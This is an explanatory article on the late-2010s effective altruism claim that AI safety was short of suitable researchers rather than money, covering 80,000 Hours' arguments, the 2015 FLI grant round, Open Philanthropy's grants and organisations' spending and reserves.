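# The late-2010s claim that AI safety was short of talent rather than money

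## Who made the claim, and whom was it meant to persuade?

From about 2015 to 2020, 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that gives careers advice, told its readers that AI safety had more money than suitable people to spend it on. AI safety here means technical research, and some policy work, that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. The leaders of roughly twenty allied organisations mostly agreed. Both 80,000 Hours and these leaders belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. The leaders answered for EA organisations in general, only some of which worked on AI, and this affects how to interpret almost every number in the debate.

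### A movement that began with donations

The movement's first institutions focused on donations. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. In 80,000 Hours' *Interview with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell* (2013), he said that he had been working at a hedge fund and wanted to give money away, but could find nothing that compared charities' results. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income, followed in 2009. People who joined through groups like these tended to think of their contribution as money.

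William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in Oxford in October 2011. The name refers to the length of a typical career, which Todd explained in an interview at the Hoover Institution as 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Its career advice is free, and its typical reader in those years was young, with a good degree and several options.

80,000 Hours at first offered such a reader a surprising option, earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The alternative is direct work, which means working on the problem oneself, for example in research, policy or operations. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, argued for earning to give using the example of an invented graduate called Sophie. She can work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world on $50,000 a year,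 or she can take a career that pays $150,000 on average and donate two thirds of it. She lives on $50,000 either way, but her donations would pay for two charity workers, whereas by joining the charity she would add only herself. She can also give to the best charity she knows of and switch to another if she changes her mind.

MacAskill's last argument concerned replaceability, meaning who would have done a job if the person hired had not taken it, and what each would have done instead. If Sophie would save ten lives a week in the charity job and the runner-up would save nine, her taking the job saves one extra life a week. Whoever took the lucrative job in her place would probably give little away, so nearly all the good done by her donations would be additional. MacAskill then combined some guesses that he called conservative: Sophie funds two workers, their charity is ten times as cost-effective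 as the one she would have joined, and half the good of her own charity job would have happened without her. On those guesses, she does 40 times as much good by donating as by taking the charity job (20 units against half a unit).

How much difference Sophie makes depends on the runner-up. If the charity can find nobody else, the job stays empty without her and all ten lives depend on her. 80,000 Hours conceded much of this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). An employer may fail to fill a skilled job at the same salary, the best candidate may be far better than the second best, and the person who loses out may do good somewhere else. The article ended with an apology, because its author feared that the simple version of the argument had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours. The later claim about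 scarce talent is, in a sense, the Sophie argument applied to a job with no runner-up.

### The reader 80,000 Hours had in mind

In the same month, July 2015, MacAskill described in a post for 80,000 Hours (2015) how far its advice had moved. In a straw poll, he had asked the team what share of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. The four answers, including his own, were 10, 15, 15 and 20 per cent. He also regretted that the early marketing had led with earning to give, because the idea was more memorable than anything else 80,000 Hours recommended and journalists loved it. 80,000 Hours now had to persuade some of the same people it had earlier helped convince of nearly the opposite. MacAskill still thought that far too few altruistic people outside the movement considered earning to give at all, so his correction was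 meant for those already inside it.

Todd (2015), in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, narrowed the audience again. He addressed people who already thought they could do substantially more good than by sending cash to the world's poorest, and he granted that money is the main shortage for cash transfers. He wanted to persuade people inside the movement who were free to choose a career, leaned towards a large salary, and cared about causes such as AI safety that he thought money alone could not advance. He was comparing two ways of contributing, though some readers later took him to be making a claim about job vacancies.

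### The funder and the employers

The money that Todd was least worried about came largely from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They are giving away most of a multibillion-dollar fortune through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to the Daily Herald. Good Ventures granted $2 million to GiveWell's top charities at the end of 2012 and had formed a partnership with GiveWell by April 2013. GiveWell moved a little over $9.5 million to those charities in all of 2012, so a foundation with billions to spend was a very large new partner.

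GiveWell's usual method suited charities with measurable results, but a fortune of that size called for a wider search. Karnofsky (2013), in *Update on GiveWell’s Plans for 2013*, described research into new causes under the name GiveWell Labs. This effort was renamed the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, according to a note added to GiveWell's *The track record of policy-oriented philanthropy*. It later separated from GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. It made grants in AI safety and also funded the growth of the movement. Beckstead (2017), in *EA Community Building*, described his job there as supporting that growth.

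Six employers come up again and again in the argument about AI safety staff:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked mainly on the mathematics of building capable systems that reliably pursue the goals their designers intend.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied large-scale threats to humanity, with AI prominent among them.
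- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University covered a similar range of threats.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, did academic research on systems that learn what people want.
- OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco that began in 2015 as a nonprofit, had a safety team working beside the researchers who built its models.
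- DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had a safety team too.

These six organisations supplied seven of the 37 participants in the 2018 survey by 80,000 Hours (2018). Open Philanthropy supplied four, and many of the others worked on animal welfare, global poverty or the movement's own growth. The circle was close, and when Karnofsky appeared on the 80,000 Hours (2018) podcast that February, the organisation's director of research, Robert Wiblin, introduced him as one of the most significant figures in the development of effective altruism. People in this circle knew the hiring problem at first hand, but they also shared many assumptions, and a funder was answering the same questions as organisations that depended on grants.

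### What the terms meant

Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference work on the movement's ideas, gives the example of two organisations with ten staff each. Organisation A has $5 million a year and can afford more people, but has found no one suitable in a year of active hiring. Organisation B has under $1 million, which only just covers its costs, so it cannot pay the several suitably talented people who have written to it asking for work. A is more talent constrained and B is more funding constrained, and most real organisations fall somewhere between the two. The same example appears in the EA Forum's *Talent vs. funding constraints*, where A has a "talent gap" and B a "funding gap".

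The example leaves open why A's post is empty. Perhaps nobody suitable exists, or perhaps suitable people applied but A could not identify them or had nobody free to train them. An outsider would see an empty post in either case.

Todd's own definition concerned causes rather than single organisations. In the 80,000 Hours article, he wrote that a cause is constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would create much more progress than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. For example, suppose a researcher's salary is $70,000 a year. If the field could use a $70,000 donation to hire someone just as good, the donation and the researcher are worth about the same, and there is no talent constraint. If the donation would go unspent, the researcher is worth much more. A cause is funding constrained when extra money would buy substantial progress because usable people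 and projects lack funding.

This definition always refers to a particular type of talent, so a cause can badly need one kind of researcher and have no use for another. Todd also allowed that money can always be turned into talent at some rate. In a talent-constrained cause, this is slow and expensive because employers have to pay unusually high salaries or wait years while people train.

By 2018, when 80,000 Hours published *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, a third version was also in use. On this version, an organisation is talent constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. This is useful to a person choosing between the two, but it mixes the organisation's needs with the candidate's salary elsewhere. 80,000 Hours gave the example of two organisations, neither very short of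 money, where one needs a chief operating officer and the other needs a lead community organiser. Each hire would add equal value, but the second organisation looks more talent constrained merely because good community organisers could not earn as much in business and so would have less to donate.

### Karnofsky's remark

Karnofsky's career advice already contained the idea behind the 2015 article. In the April 2013 interview he offered a rough formula in which a job's social impact is E times S, where E is how good you are at the job and S is how much good each unit of your efficiency does. Since E is far easier to estimate than S, he advised people to start from what they were good at. He also gave no special place to earning to give. When he thought about the good a software company does, he said, he thought first of what its software does for the world, and only then of what an employee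 could earn and give to charity.

Karnofsky's best-known line on this came in a conference call about careers, when he said GiveWell was a little bit "money heavy and knowledge poor". Todd quoted the line in 2015 and dated it to 2013, but *Conference Call on Altruistic Career Choice* (Karnofsky, 2014) dates the call to 23 January 2014, so Todd's year is probably a slip. Karnofsky thought the bottleneck had more to do with finding knowledgeable people who could get things done, and he doubted that more money would buy proportionately more knowledge and ability. He still called more money "definitely very helpful" and thought the imbalance might be temporary.

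The passage Todd quoted is about GiveWell and the wider movement, and does not mention AI. In it, Karnofsky wanted people to go into many different fields and become very good at things the movement could not yet do. He was not asking for more applicants, so his advice differed from telling a mathematician that MIRI needs staff. He had also tailored it to his listeners. 80,000 Hours had advertised the call to its mailing list, and most of those who joined were early in their careers and felt they could succeed at many things. Karnofsky wrote afterwards that he would have told people with a different profile something very different.

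By August 2014, 80,000 Hours had interviewed Karnofsky for *Holden Karnofsky on cause selection* (2014) to find out how far Open Philanthropy's conclusions about causes for donors also applied to people choosing careers. They do not fully apply. Todd later reported, for example, that Karnofsky thought climate policy was an important field for talented people to enter, even though Open Philanthropy had judged that it was not very short of funds. Todd's 2015 argument is a short step from the idea that a cause can be a poor place for a donation but a good place for a career.

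### The claim in dates

- 27 November 2015: Todd published the article on talent gaps.
- August 2016: 80,000 Hours surveyed 16 EA organisations about their hiring needs. The results came out the following March as 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017).
- August 2017: A second survey took place, mostly at a meeting of EA leaders in Oakland, California. Its results appeared in November in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017).
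- October 2018: 80,000 Hours published the third survey, the one with 37 participants.
- October 2018 to spring 2019: People in the movement disputed the claim in public, largely on the EA Forum, its main discussion site. Some of them had applied for jobs and failed to get one.
- 12 November 2018: 80,000 Hours published its list of nine misconceptions about talent gaps and accepted part of the blame for them.
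- April 2019: A new note at the head of the 2015 article warned that the page might mislead anyone who did not also read the clarifications.
- 2019: EA leaders answered a further survey, which the blogger agent18 lists with those of 2017 and 2018.
- August 2021: A second note on the 2015 article sent readers to an update on how the balance of funding and people had changed over the previous five years.

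## Why did 80,000 Hours conclude in 2015 that people were scarcer than money?

Benjamin Todd's article of November 2015 is mainly about the movement's early focus on donations, which had led it to look for causes that were short of money. He suspected that the movement's founders might have chosen different causes if they had asked which job a talented young person should take. The article discusses AI only in one paragraph and in an example in a footnote.

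He then argued that most causes the movement already favoured lacked people more than money, that the imbalance would grow over the next two to five years, and that it might last indefinitely. If all this was right, too many people were planning to earn to give.

### The definition as a ratio

In symbols, Todd's comparison between one more worker of type X and the worker's salary is a ratio of marginal products:

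R = A ÷ (w × b)

A is the progress one more worker of type X adds in a year, w is the worker's salary, and b is the progress one more dollar adds. The denominator is therefore the progress that donating the salary would add. The cause is constrained by talent X when R is much larger than 1, though Todd did not say how much larger.

Some invented numbers show how the ratio behaves. Suppose a researcher earns $60,000 and adds 12 units of progress a year.

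- If equally good candidates are waiting for a salary, a $60,000 donation also adds 12 units, and R is 1.
- If employers would have to triple the salary to attract anyone as good, the donation buys a third of a researcher and adds 4 units, so R is 3.
- If nobody suitable will come this year at any price, and the money goes on workshops worth 1 unit, R is 12.

The researcher is equally productive in all three cases, and only the field's ability to use money changes. The ratio can therefore be high because money is hard to spend well, even if the recruit is unexceptional.

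Todd also gave economists a version that uses elasticities, meaning the percentage rise in output from a one per cent rise in an input. The two versions agree if "funding" means the wage bill for that type of worker. With L such workers and total output P, the elasticity is A × L ÷ P for workers and b × w × L ÷ P for their wage bill, and dividing the first by the second gives R.

Nobody can observe A or b directly, so Todd proposed asking leaders in a cause how they would trade extra funding against potential hires. 80,000 Hours had already asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000 and two were in the millions. Todd took this as a sign that biomedical research was short of people, though he acknowledged many complications. The evidence is four people's guesses about a hypothetical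 trade, and the later surveys of EA leaders used much the same method.

### Causes that money could not easily help

Todd listed several areas that he thought the movement had neglected because donors could do little there. A philanthropist cannot easily buy better relations between America and China, but a young person could join the foreign service and become an expert. In science, the best young researchers are far more productive than typical ones and usually get academic posts anyway, so extra funding mostly supports less productive people. He claimed only that hardly anyone in the movement had looked into these areas, not that they were the best options. The areas all needed unusual skills, innovation or leadership, which are hard for an outsider to pay for.

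He then turned to causes the movement already supported. In international development, GiveWell would recommend any new charity that met its criteria, and so give it access to tens of millions of dollars. Most organisations working on the movement's own growth told him they struggled more with hiring than with fundraising.

Besides cash transfers, his main exception was factory farming. Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators had told him that vegan advocacy charities had plenty of enthusiastic volunteers but too little money to hire them. Even there, he thought potential leaders and innovators were scarce. He also thought people could become scarcer than money if meat substitutes turned out to be the best approach, since companies and universities could develop those.

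### The paragraph on AI safety

For AI safety, Todd offered five pieces of evidence, and they differ a good deal in kind:

- FHI and CSER had recently raised large academic grants for safety research and "may not be able to fill all their positions with talented researchers". The grants are on public record, but the unfilled posts were a prediction.
- Elon Musk had donated $10 million through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation in Boston. Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, its estimate of what the remaining high-quality proposals needed. This is also on record, though it depends on a funder's judgement of quality.
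- Other major funders, including billionaires, wanted to pay for safety researchers but thought there was not enough talent in the pool. Todd named none of them, so this is private testimony that readers could not check.
- The skills take many years to gain and few people were interested in the research, so even higher salaries would not help significantly. Todd gave no figures for this, and whether higher pay would have helped became a dispute of its own.
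- Some funders doubted that the research was tractable and wanted to see someone make progress first. Earlier demonstrations of progress had brought in large increases in funding. This is testimony too.

The doubt about tractability does not really belong in an argument about scarce talent. Todd had a separate category for intractable causes, in which extra money and extra people both achieve little. A donor who doubts tractability is waiting for a result, and more applicants alone would not change the donor's mind. Todd reasonably read this as a need for somebody who could produce that result. But until the donor is convinced, the money is not available, and a researcher waiting for a grant would experience that as a shortage of funding.

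FHI's experience gives the first item some support. In April, Dewey (2015) advertised a single two-year post in AI safety in *Research position on AI at Future of Humanity Institute*, and added that FHI hoped to get more funding for similar positions. By the winter FHI was advertising four research posts, three of them on AI, with applications due on 6 January 2016. A reader of the notice, *Future of Humanity Institute is hiring*, asked whether FHI was short of talent rather than funding. Someone replying for FHI wrote that it was "way more talent constrained" and that recruitment was now its biggest bottleneck, because British groups working on existential risk had raised roughly $10 million from outside the movement.

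The same reader expected FHI to get more applications than it could answer, and so was reluctant to pursue this career. The two views are compatible, since an employer can get many applications and still not fill a post. Neither the reader nor FHI said how many applicants there were or how good they were.

A week after Todd's article, *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (Oxford Martin School, 2015) announced a new centre led by Cambridge and funded by the Leverhulme Trust. In *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI*, CSER's director, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), expected at least ten or so new postdoctoral posts. This fits Todd's view that funding was growing faster than the supply of researchers. But Ó hÉigeartaigh also welcomed the grant's ten-year term because it would help make this a field in which the best people could expect lasting careers. FHI's post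 in April, by contrast, had offered two years. In his view, secure funding helps attract researchers, whereas Todd had mostly assumed that money could change their supply only slowly.

### What the 2015 grant round shows

Todd seems to have counted some of the same money in both of his first two items. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), FHI and CSER received a joint grant in July 2015 from FLI, which was passing on money from Musk and Open Philanthropy. This appears to be one of the academic grants Todd had in mind.

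The grant round is also weaker evidence for a talent shortage than Todd's summary suggests. Open Philanthropy wrote that FLI planned to spend only about $6 million of Musk's donation in this round, which was less than the good proposals would cost. It added money because promising projects would otherwise have been rejected. So in the spring of 2015, usable projects were waiting for funding, which is what Todd meant by a funding constraint. The extra million let FLI fund all the proposals its panel had judged the strongest. Todd wrote after this, when the round was no longer short of money.

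His remark that few people were interested also needs qualifying. The round drew nearly 300 applicants, and in the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, Cecilia Tilli of FHI took this as a sign of "rapidly growing interest". But applying for a grant is much easier than doing good research on an unfamiliar problem. Open Philanthropy thought the proposals were strong overall but found significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's early estimate had implied. It also suspected that the modest grants were part of the reason some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, so larger grants might have kept some able people in.

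Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) comes closest to measuring what extra money achieved. About eight of the 37 funded projects had been below the bar for funding before Open Philanthropy contributed. Based on their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy was evaluating its own grant, and some of these projects might have gone ahead without it if all the projects had received smaller budgets. Still, the results are some evidence that extra money for AI safety in 2015 could fund decent work.

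### Why a donor might still struggle to buy research

Todd's best explanation of why money might buy so little was principal-agent problems, which arise when you pay people to act for you but their goals differ from yours and you cannot easily check their work. He gave this explanation in the footnote, where he described it as new and especially uncertain.

If a donor pays ordinary computer scientists who do not care about existential risk to do AI safety research, it is very hard to tell from day to day whether they are making good progress. The questions are poorly defined, and the researchers may struggle even to guess which work the donor would find most important. Todd concluded that in practice only people who care deeply about the subject are worth hiring, however talented the others are. A donor who has already funded all the trusted people must either stop paying for this kind of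 work or pay far more to keep incentives aligned. At that point, another trusted researcher is worth much more than the money for another salary.

The FLI grants later gave this argument some support. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more concerned about proposals that were nominally about AI safety but let researchers carry on with work they would have done anyway, which is close to the problem Todd had described.

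However, the argument implies a shortage specifically of people whom funders trust, and how many there are depends partly on how well funders can judge strangers. A skilled and committed researcher whom no funder knows would be missing from Todd's pool until somebody vetted them. For AI safety, this makes the footnote more plausible than the flat statement that few people were interested, but it leaves open whether the field needed more researchers or better ways of recognising them.

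### The forecast

Todd expected the movement's money to grow much faster than its capacity for direct work. He estimated, without showing a calculation, that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in the next couple of years. Many of these people had high earning potential but had just started their careers and were not yet giving much.

The other source was Open Philanthropy, which might eventually give away as much as $8 billion. At a 5 per cent return, that sum would yield $400 million a year, and spending the principal over 40 years would add another $200 million a year. Todd concluded that Open Philanthropy, which was then spending several tens of millions a year, would have to spend "well over $400m" a year to use up the fund.

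The conclusion is about right, but adding the two figures does not give a steady budget, because the returns shrink as the fund does. At a constant 5 per cent return, spending about $466 million a year would exhaust $8 billion in 40 years, and spending $600 million a year would exhaust it in about 23.

Todd knew of nothing comparable that would expand direct work. Existing staff would gain experience and so use money better, but he doubted that this could amount to tenfold growth. New people would have to join the movement, learn the skills and earn enough trust to receive funding, and organisations would need time to grow around them. To keep the imbalance from growing, the movement would have to recruit many more new direct workers than new donors.

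None of this money was reserved for AI safety. Todd said that Open Philanthropy's billions would go to whichever causes did the most good, and people earning to give supported many kinds of charities. A large total is therefore a poor guide to AI safety's funding until funders decide on its share. The field was also still very small. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each.

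To support the forecast, Todd quoted a post that Holden Karnofsky had published ten days earlier. Karnofsky (2015), in *Should the Open Philanthropy Project be Recommending More/Larger Grants?*, called the low level of giving so far "deceptive" and expected it to rise sharply in the next year or two. But he attributed the low level to Open Philanthropy's stage of development, since it was still choosing focus areas and hiring and training staff to find grants, and it preferred careful checks to fast spending. Its first specialist in criminal justice reform already believed she could fairly easily find tens of millions of dollars' worth of good opportunities. The limit on giving came from within Open Philanthropy, so its unspent money is poor evidence that the world lacked people to fund.

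Karnofsky also thought there was a good chance that within five to ten years Open Philanthropy would see more giving opportunities than it had money to fund. He noted that foundations with budgets of several hundred million dollars a year mostly seemed to regard their money as scarce. Todd quoted the post on the coming rise in spending but did not mention this expectation, which goes against his own view of the long run.

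That view rested on three reasons, in a section Todd labelled speculative:

- The movement's organisations were good at attracting outside money. Good Ventures had come to GiveWell, and the investor Peter Thiel had supported MIRI. Governments and other philanthropists spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year that the movement could in theory draw on, and Todd found it easier to attract such funds than to hire many people from outside the movement.
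- Effective altruism appealed to people with high earning potential, especially quantitative people in finance and technology, so new members would keep bringing in money.
- Money is interchangeable, so donors can fill a funding gap quickly once somebody has found it, whereas building a trusted team takes years.

The third reason applies well to AI safety, where the work was new and hard to judge. The second could point either way, because a quantitative person in a technology company might also become a technical researcher after some years of training. The following month, Todd's colleagues were more cautious about AI safety in 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015), a career review based on conversations with leaders in the field. They wrote that some organisations, particularly those with strong academic ties, "appear to be 'talent constrained'",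 but they called this a recent development and warned that AI safety could become funding constrained again.

### Objections and advice

Todd considered three arguments for continuing to focus on money. First, anyone can help fill a funding gap, but few people suit any given job, so research into where to donate is useful to more readers. Second, the effects of money are easier to measure. A charity can test a standard programme in a randomised trial and then expand it, but there is no such test for a new researcher or policy expert. Third, someone who is 30 per cent altruistic can donate 30 per cent of their income, but few jobs would let them spend 30 per cent of the week on AI safety.

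He accepted all three to some extent. He agreed that the movement had been right to start with money and thought it should keep promoting donations. But he wanted more of its most committed members to move towards direct work, fewer new fundraising projects, more people exploring fields such as foreign policy, and better ways of matching people to jobs. He thought 80,000 Hours could play a major role in that matching, so his own organisation stood to gain if readers accepted the argument. Among the needs he listed in global catastrophic risks were AI risk researchers, and managers and operations staff for AI safety institutes.

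He still thought earning to give made sense for some readers, including people who were an excellent fit for a very lucrative career such as quantitative trading, people who were deeply unsure which cause to support and wanted to save money until they knew, and people who were already doing well at earning to give.

Todd was mainly arguing against a recent EA Forum post, which claimed that 50 to 80 per cent of the movement should earn to give in the long run. The post based its case on the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that needs only a couple of people to run and can absorb millions of dollars. Todd replied that GiveWell had picked this charity precisely because it could use so much money, and that starting from FHI instead would lead to the opposite conclusion.

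FHI is also a selected example, and Todd tried to get around this problem by saying that more causes were now short of talent than of funding. But you can't tell from the number of causes how many people should switch. One more researcher might be worth ten times their salary to AI safety even if the field had room for only a few dozen. By December 2015, FHI, CSER and the new Leverhulme centre had announced about fifteen posts, and the Leverhulme centre's research posts would probably not begin until April 2017.

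## How much money and how many people did AI safety have between 2015 and 2020?

AI safety was so small in 2015 that a single grant competition, run by FLI mostly with Elon Musk's money, could change the size of the field. Every applicant had to name a sum, so we know roughly how much money they asked for and how much they got.

### The 2015 applicants

Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had received about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million. Tegmark, a physicist who helped found FLI, called this response overwhelming, given the short notice and unusual topic. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter of the applicants to write full proposals. On 1 July, Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million over three years. That sum included $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy,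 a grant that Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates to August. The final total is slightly uncertain because FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists it as $6.5 million.

On these figures, about one applicant in eight won a grant, and FLI awarded about 7 cents for every dollar requested. The average request was about $330,000 and the average award about $190,000. About half of the roughly 75 teams that reached the second stage got no grant.

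The $93 million in unmet requests may overstate how badly the field lacked money, because an application shows only that somebody would like a grant. The Future of Life Institute had invited applications from researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions, in subjects from law and philosophy to computer security. Many of them presumably already had a salary and would have carried on with other research if they were turned down. And since the strongest proposals all got funding, most of the unmet requests were probably for work that the reviewers thought was weaker. How short of money the field was therefore depends heavily on how well they judged that work.

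Their judgement seems to have been rough. Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2017 review of the round that Dario Amodei, an AI researcher advising it, had argued for 11 proposals at the end of the first stage. Ten advanced, probably because of his support, and four of those won grants. Amodei also sat on the review panel, so the four grants don't independently confirm his judgement. Still, about a tenth of the winning projects apparently got past the first stage because one well-informed person argued for them, and other good proposals may have had no such advocate.

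The same review gives little reason to think that most of the rejected applicants were good. Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the round before he joined Open Philanthropy, thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Those 13 were about a third of the 37 winners, although Dewey had little confidence in these judgements because he had not examined the projects in depth. Eight of the grants went to people or organisations within effective altruism who might well have done similar work anyway. If a funder with billions of dollars wanted to fund only about a third of the winners, it would presumably have wanted to fund few of the 260 or so rejected applicants. This supports Todd's view that funders saw few people worth funding.

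However, a funder's priorities can change. Open Philanthropy doubted that it would have funded any of the round's six policy and strategy projects directly. Two years later, it gave $55 million to a new think tank on technology policy. The six projects may simply have been weak, but some people who looked unfundable in 2017 may have been working on the right subject before funders were interested in it.

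### Grants too small for a full-time researcher

Many of the winning projects ran for three years, with an average budget of about $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy noted with some surprise that a single graduate student would normally cost more. FLI had advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 stood a better chance.

The 37 projects did not each support a full-time researcher. For example, *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, received $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI. Together, the two grants paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website.

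Musk's money caused a different problem because FLI had to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If the panel chose some one-year projects, part of the money for the second and third years would have no use. Open Philanthropy's contribution let FLI fund shorter projects as well.

Howie Lempel, who handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, also helped restructure about ten of the budgets. He later thought the benefits of taking part had been worth the money, but he was less confident they had been worth the substantial time he had spent. Here the scarce resource was a grantmaker's time, which was needed to read the proposals, talk to experts and rework the budgets. Open Philanthropy was still hiring people for such work.

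Open Philanthropy also thought the field was too young for anyone to be confident about which lines of research would matter, so it hoped the round would support people from many backgrounds who took different approaches. This is a good reason to make many small grants, but small grants take much more staff time per dollar than large ones.

### Open Philanthropy's later grants

Open Philanthropy's giving in the area began to rise considerably in about 2016, according to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*. Its grants between then and 2020 included:

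- **May 2017:** $100,000 to FLI, mainly to organise another request for technical proposals, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — General Support*.
- **2017:** $1.5 million for a group working on AI policy at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles.
- **2018:** $13.4 million to FHI over three years, largely but not entirely for AI safety research.
- **2018 and 2019:** full funding for seven and then eight doctoral students through the AI Fellows programme, which did not require them to work on safety.
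- **2019:** $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington.

These sums can't be added together to give AI safety's budget, because some of the money paid for other work. CSET worked mainly on near-term questions about AI and national security. Its $55 million was not available to mathematicians who wanted to do technical safety research, or to the small groups already doing it. FHI, whose grant came to about $4.5 million a year, also studied other threats to humanity.

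By December 2019, Open Philanthropy had listed four AI grants for that year, worth more in total than the 11 it listed for 2018. Making fewer, larger grants can help a funder that is short of staff spend more, but the field's income can then rise steeply without making it easier for an unknown researcher to get a grant.

### Estimates of spending and staff

The most careful early estimate of the field's spending is AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar. He counted organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and left out mainstream computer science that might prove relevant. Where an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, he estimated the share. He also tried to count money when the work happened rather than when a funder announced the grant, so a three-year grant does not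 appear as a single jump.

For 2018 to 2020, the table below gives only the combined spending of four organisations: MIRI, CHAI, Ought and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). Ought was a new nonprofit in San Francisco that tested ways of splitting hard tasks into parts that people can check. GCRI was a small group that studied several kinds of catastrophe. These totals leave out FHI and the teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, so they are not comparable with the broader estimates for earlier years.

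| Year | What the figure covers | Money | Researchers | Money per researcher | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Whole field, from AI Impacts | $1.75 million | No count | – | Covers MIRI and FHI, which did nearly all the work |
| 2015 | Whole field, same definition | $3.28 million | No count | – | Industry spending is a rough guess |
| 2016 | Whole field, same definition | $6.56 million | About 10 to 14 at four technical groups | Cannot be calculated | The count of people covers only part of the field |
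| 2016 | MIRI alone | $1.75 million | 7 research fellows | $250,000 | The budget also paid for other staff and activities |
| 2017 | Whole field, forecast | $10.5 million | No count | – | Depends on how fast new centres could hire |
| 2018 | Four organisations | $5.84 million | No count | – | Includes some work on other risks |
| 2019 | Same four | $9.25 million | No count | – | As for 2018 |
| 2020 | Same four, planned | $11.7 million | No count | – | A plan made at the end of 2019 |

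The count of 10 to 14 people at the end of 2016 consists of MIRI's seven research fellows, the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers at DeepMind, and perhaps one or two more at OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google AI laboratory. Most of the DeepMind researchers had joined right at the end of the year. The $6.56 million also paid for FHI, university projects and work on strategy, so dividing it by a dozen people, which gives about $550,000 each, is meaningless.

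The industry figures are also of little use for working out spending per researcher, because AI Impacts estimated industry spending by assuming that each researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. Dividing that spending by the number of researchers just gives $300,000 again.

These figures show the field's spending roughly doubling each year from 2014 to 2016, but some of this growth involved no new researchers. Several important people moved from MIRI, FLI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI. In the estimates, someone who leaves a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI becomes about ten times as expensive, although the number of people in the field stays the same. The higher cost is probably a sign that researchers were scarce, but these laboratories were competing for people who understood machine learning, whether or not they worked on safety.

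A rough calculation suggests that most of the growth in 2016 also came from the FLI round, a single competition with two funders. AI Impacts assumed that grantees would spend nothing in 2015 and 37 per cent of their money in 2016. On a total of $7 million, that comes to about $2.6 million, compared with growth of about $3.3 million for the whole field.

AI Impacts warned that slow hiring at new academic centres would hold back spending in 2017, which fits Todd's claim. But it noted that the grants supporting FLI's researchers and FHI would end in 2018, which could create a "funding cliff", though FLI had already announced a second round. A young researcher could therefore hear that the field had money to spare and still not be sure of a salary two years later.

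### Money in reserve

Spending figures include only money that organisations managed to use, so they cannot tell you whether more was waiting. Reserves come closer to answering that. At the end of 2019, five organisations had roughly the following sums in cash and pledges:

| Organisation | Spent in 2019 | Planned for 2020 | Cash and pledges | Years of the 2020 plan covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
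| CHAI | $2.0 million | $2.15 million | $4.65 million | 2.2 |
| MIRI | $6.0 million | $6.8 million | $9.35 million | 1.4 |
| GCRI | $0.25 million | $0.25 million | $0.31 million | 1.2 |
| AI Impacts | $0.32 million | $0.33 million | $0.27 million | 0.8 |
| Ought | $1.0 million | $2.5 million | $1.8 million | 0.7 |

CHAI is the best example of an organisation with money it could not quickly use. It had expected to spend around $3 million in 2019, but it spent $2 million and still had enough money for more than two years. It may have found too few suitable people, or the university may have moved slowly. Its reserves are also less striking than they look, because an academic centre needs to know it can fund a doctoral student for several years before taking one on.

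MIRI's record fits the claim less well. Its budget was $1.75 million in 2016, and it spent $3.75 million in 2018 and $6 million in 2019. In 2019, MIRI alone spent nearly as much as AI Impacts had estimated for the whole field three years earlier. *Timeline of AI safety* records that some people who had got rich from cryptocurrency donated to MIRI in 2017. MIRI evidently found ways to use the extra money, and its 2019 spending exceeded the $4.8 million it had budgeted.

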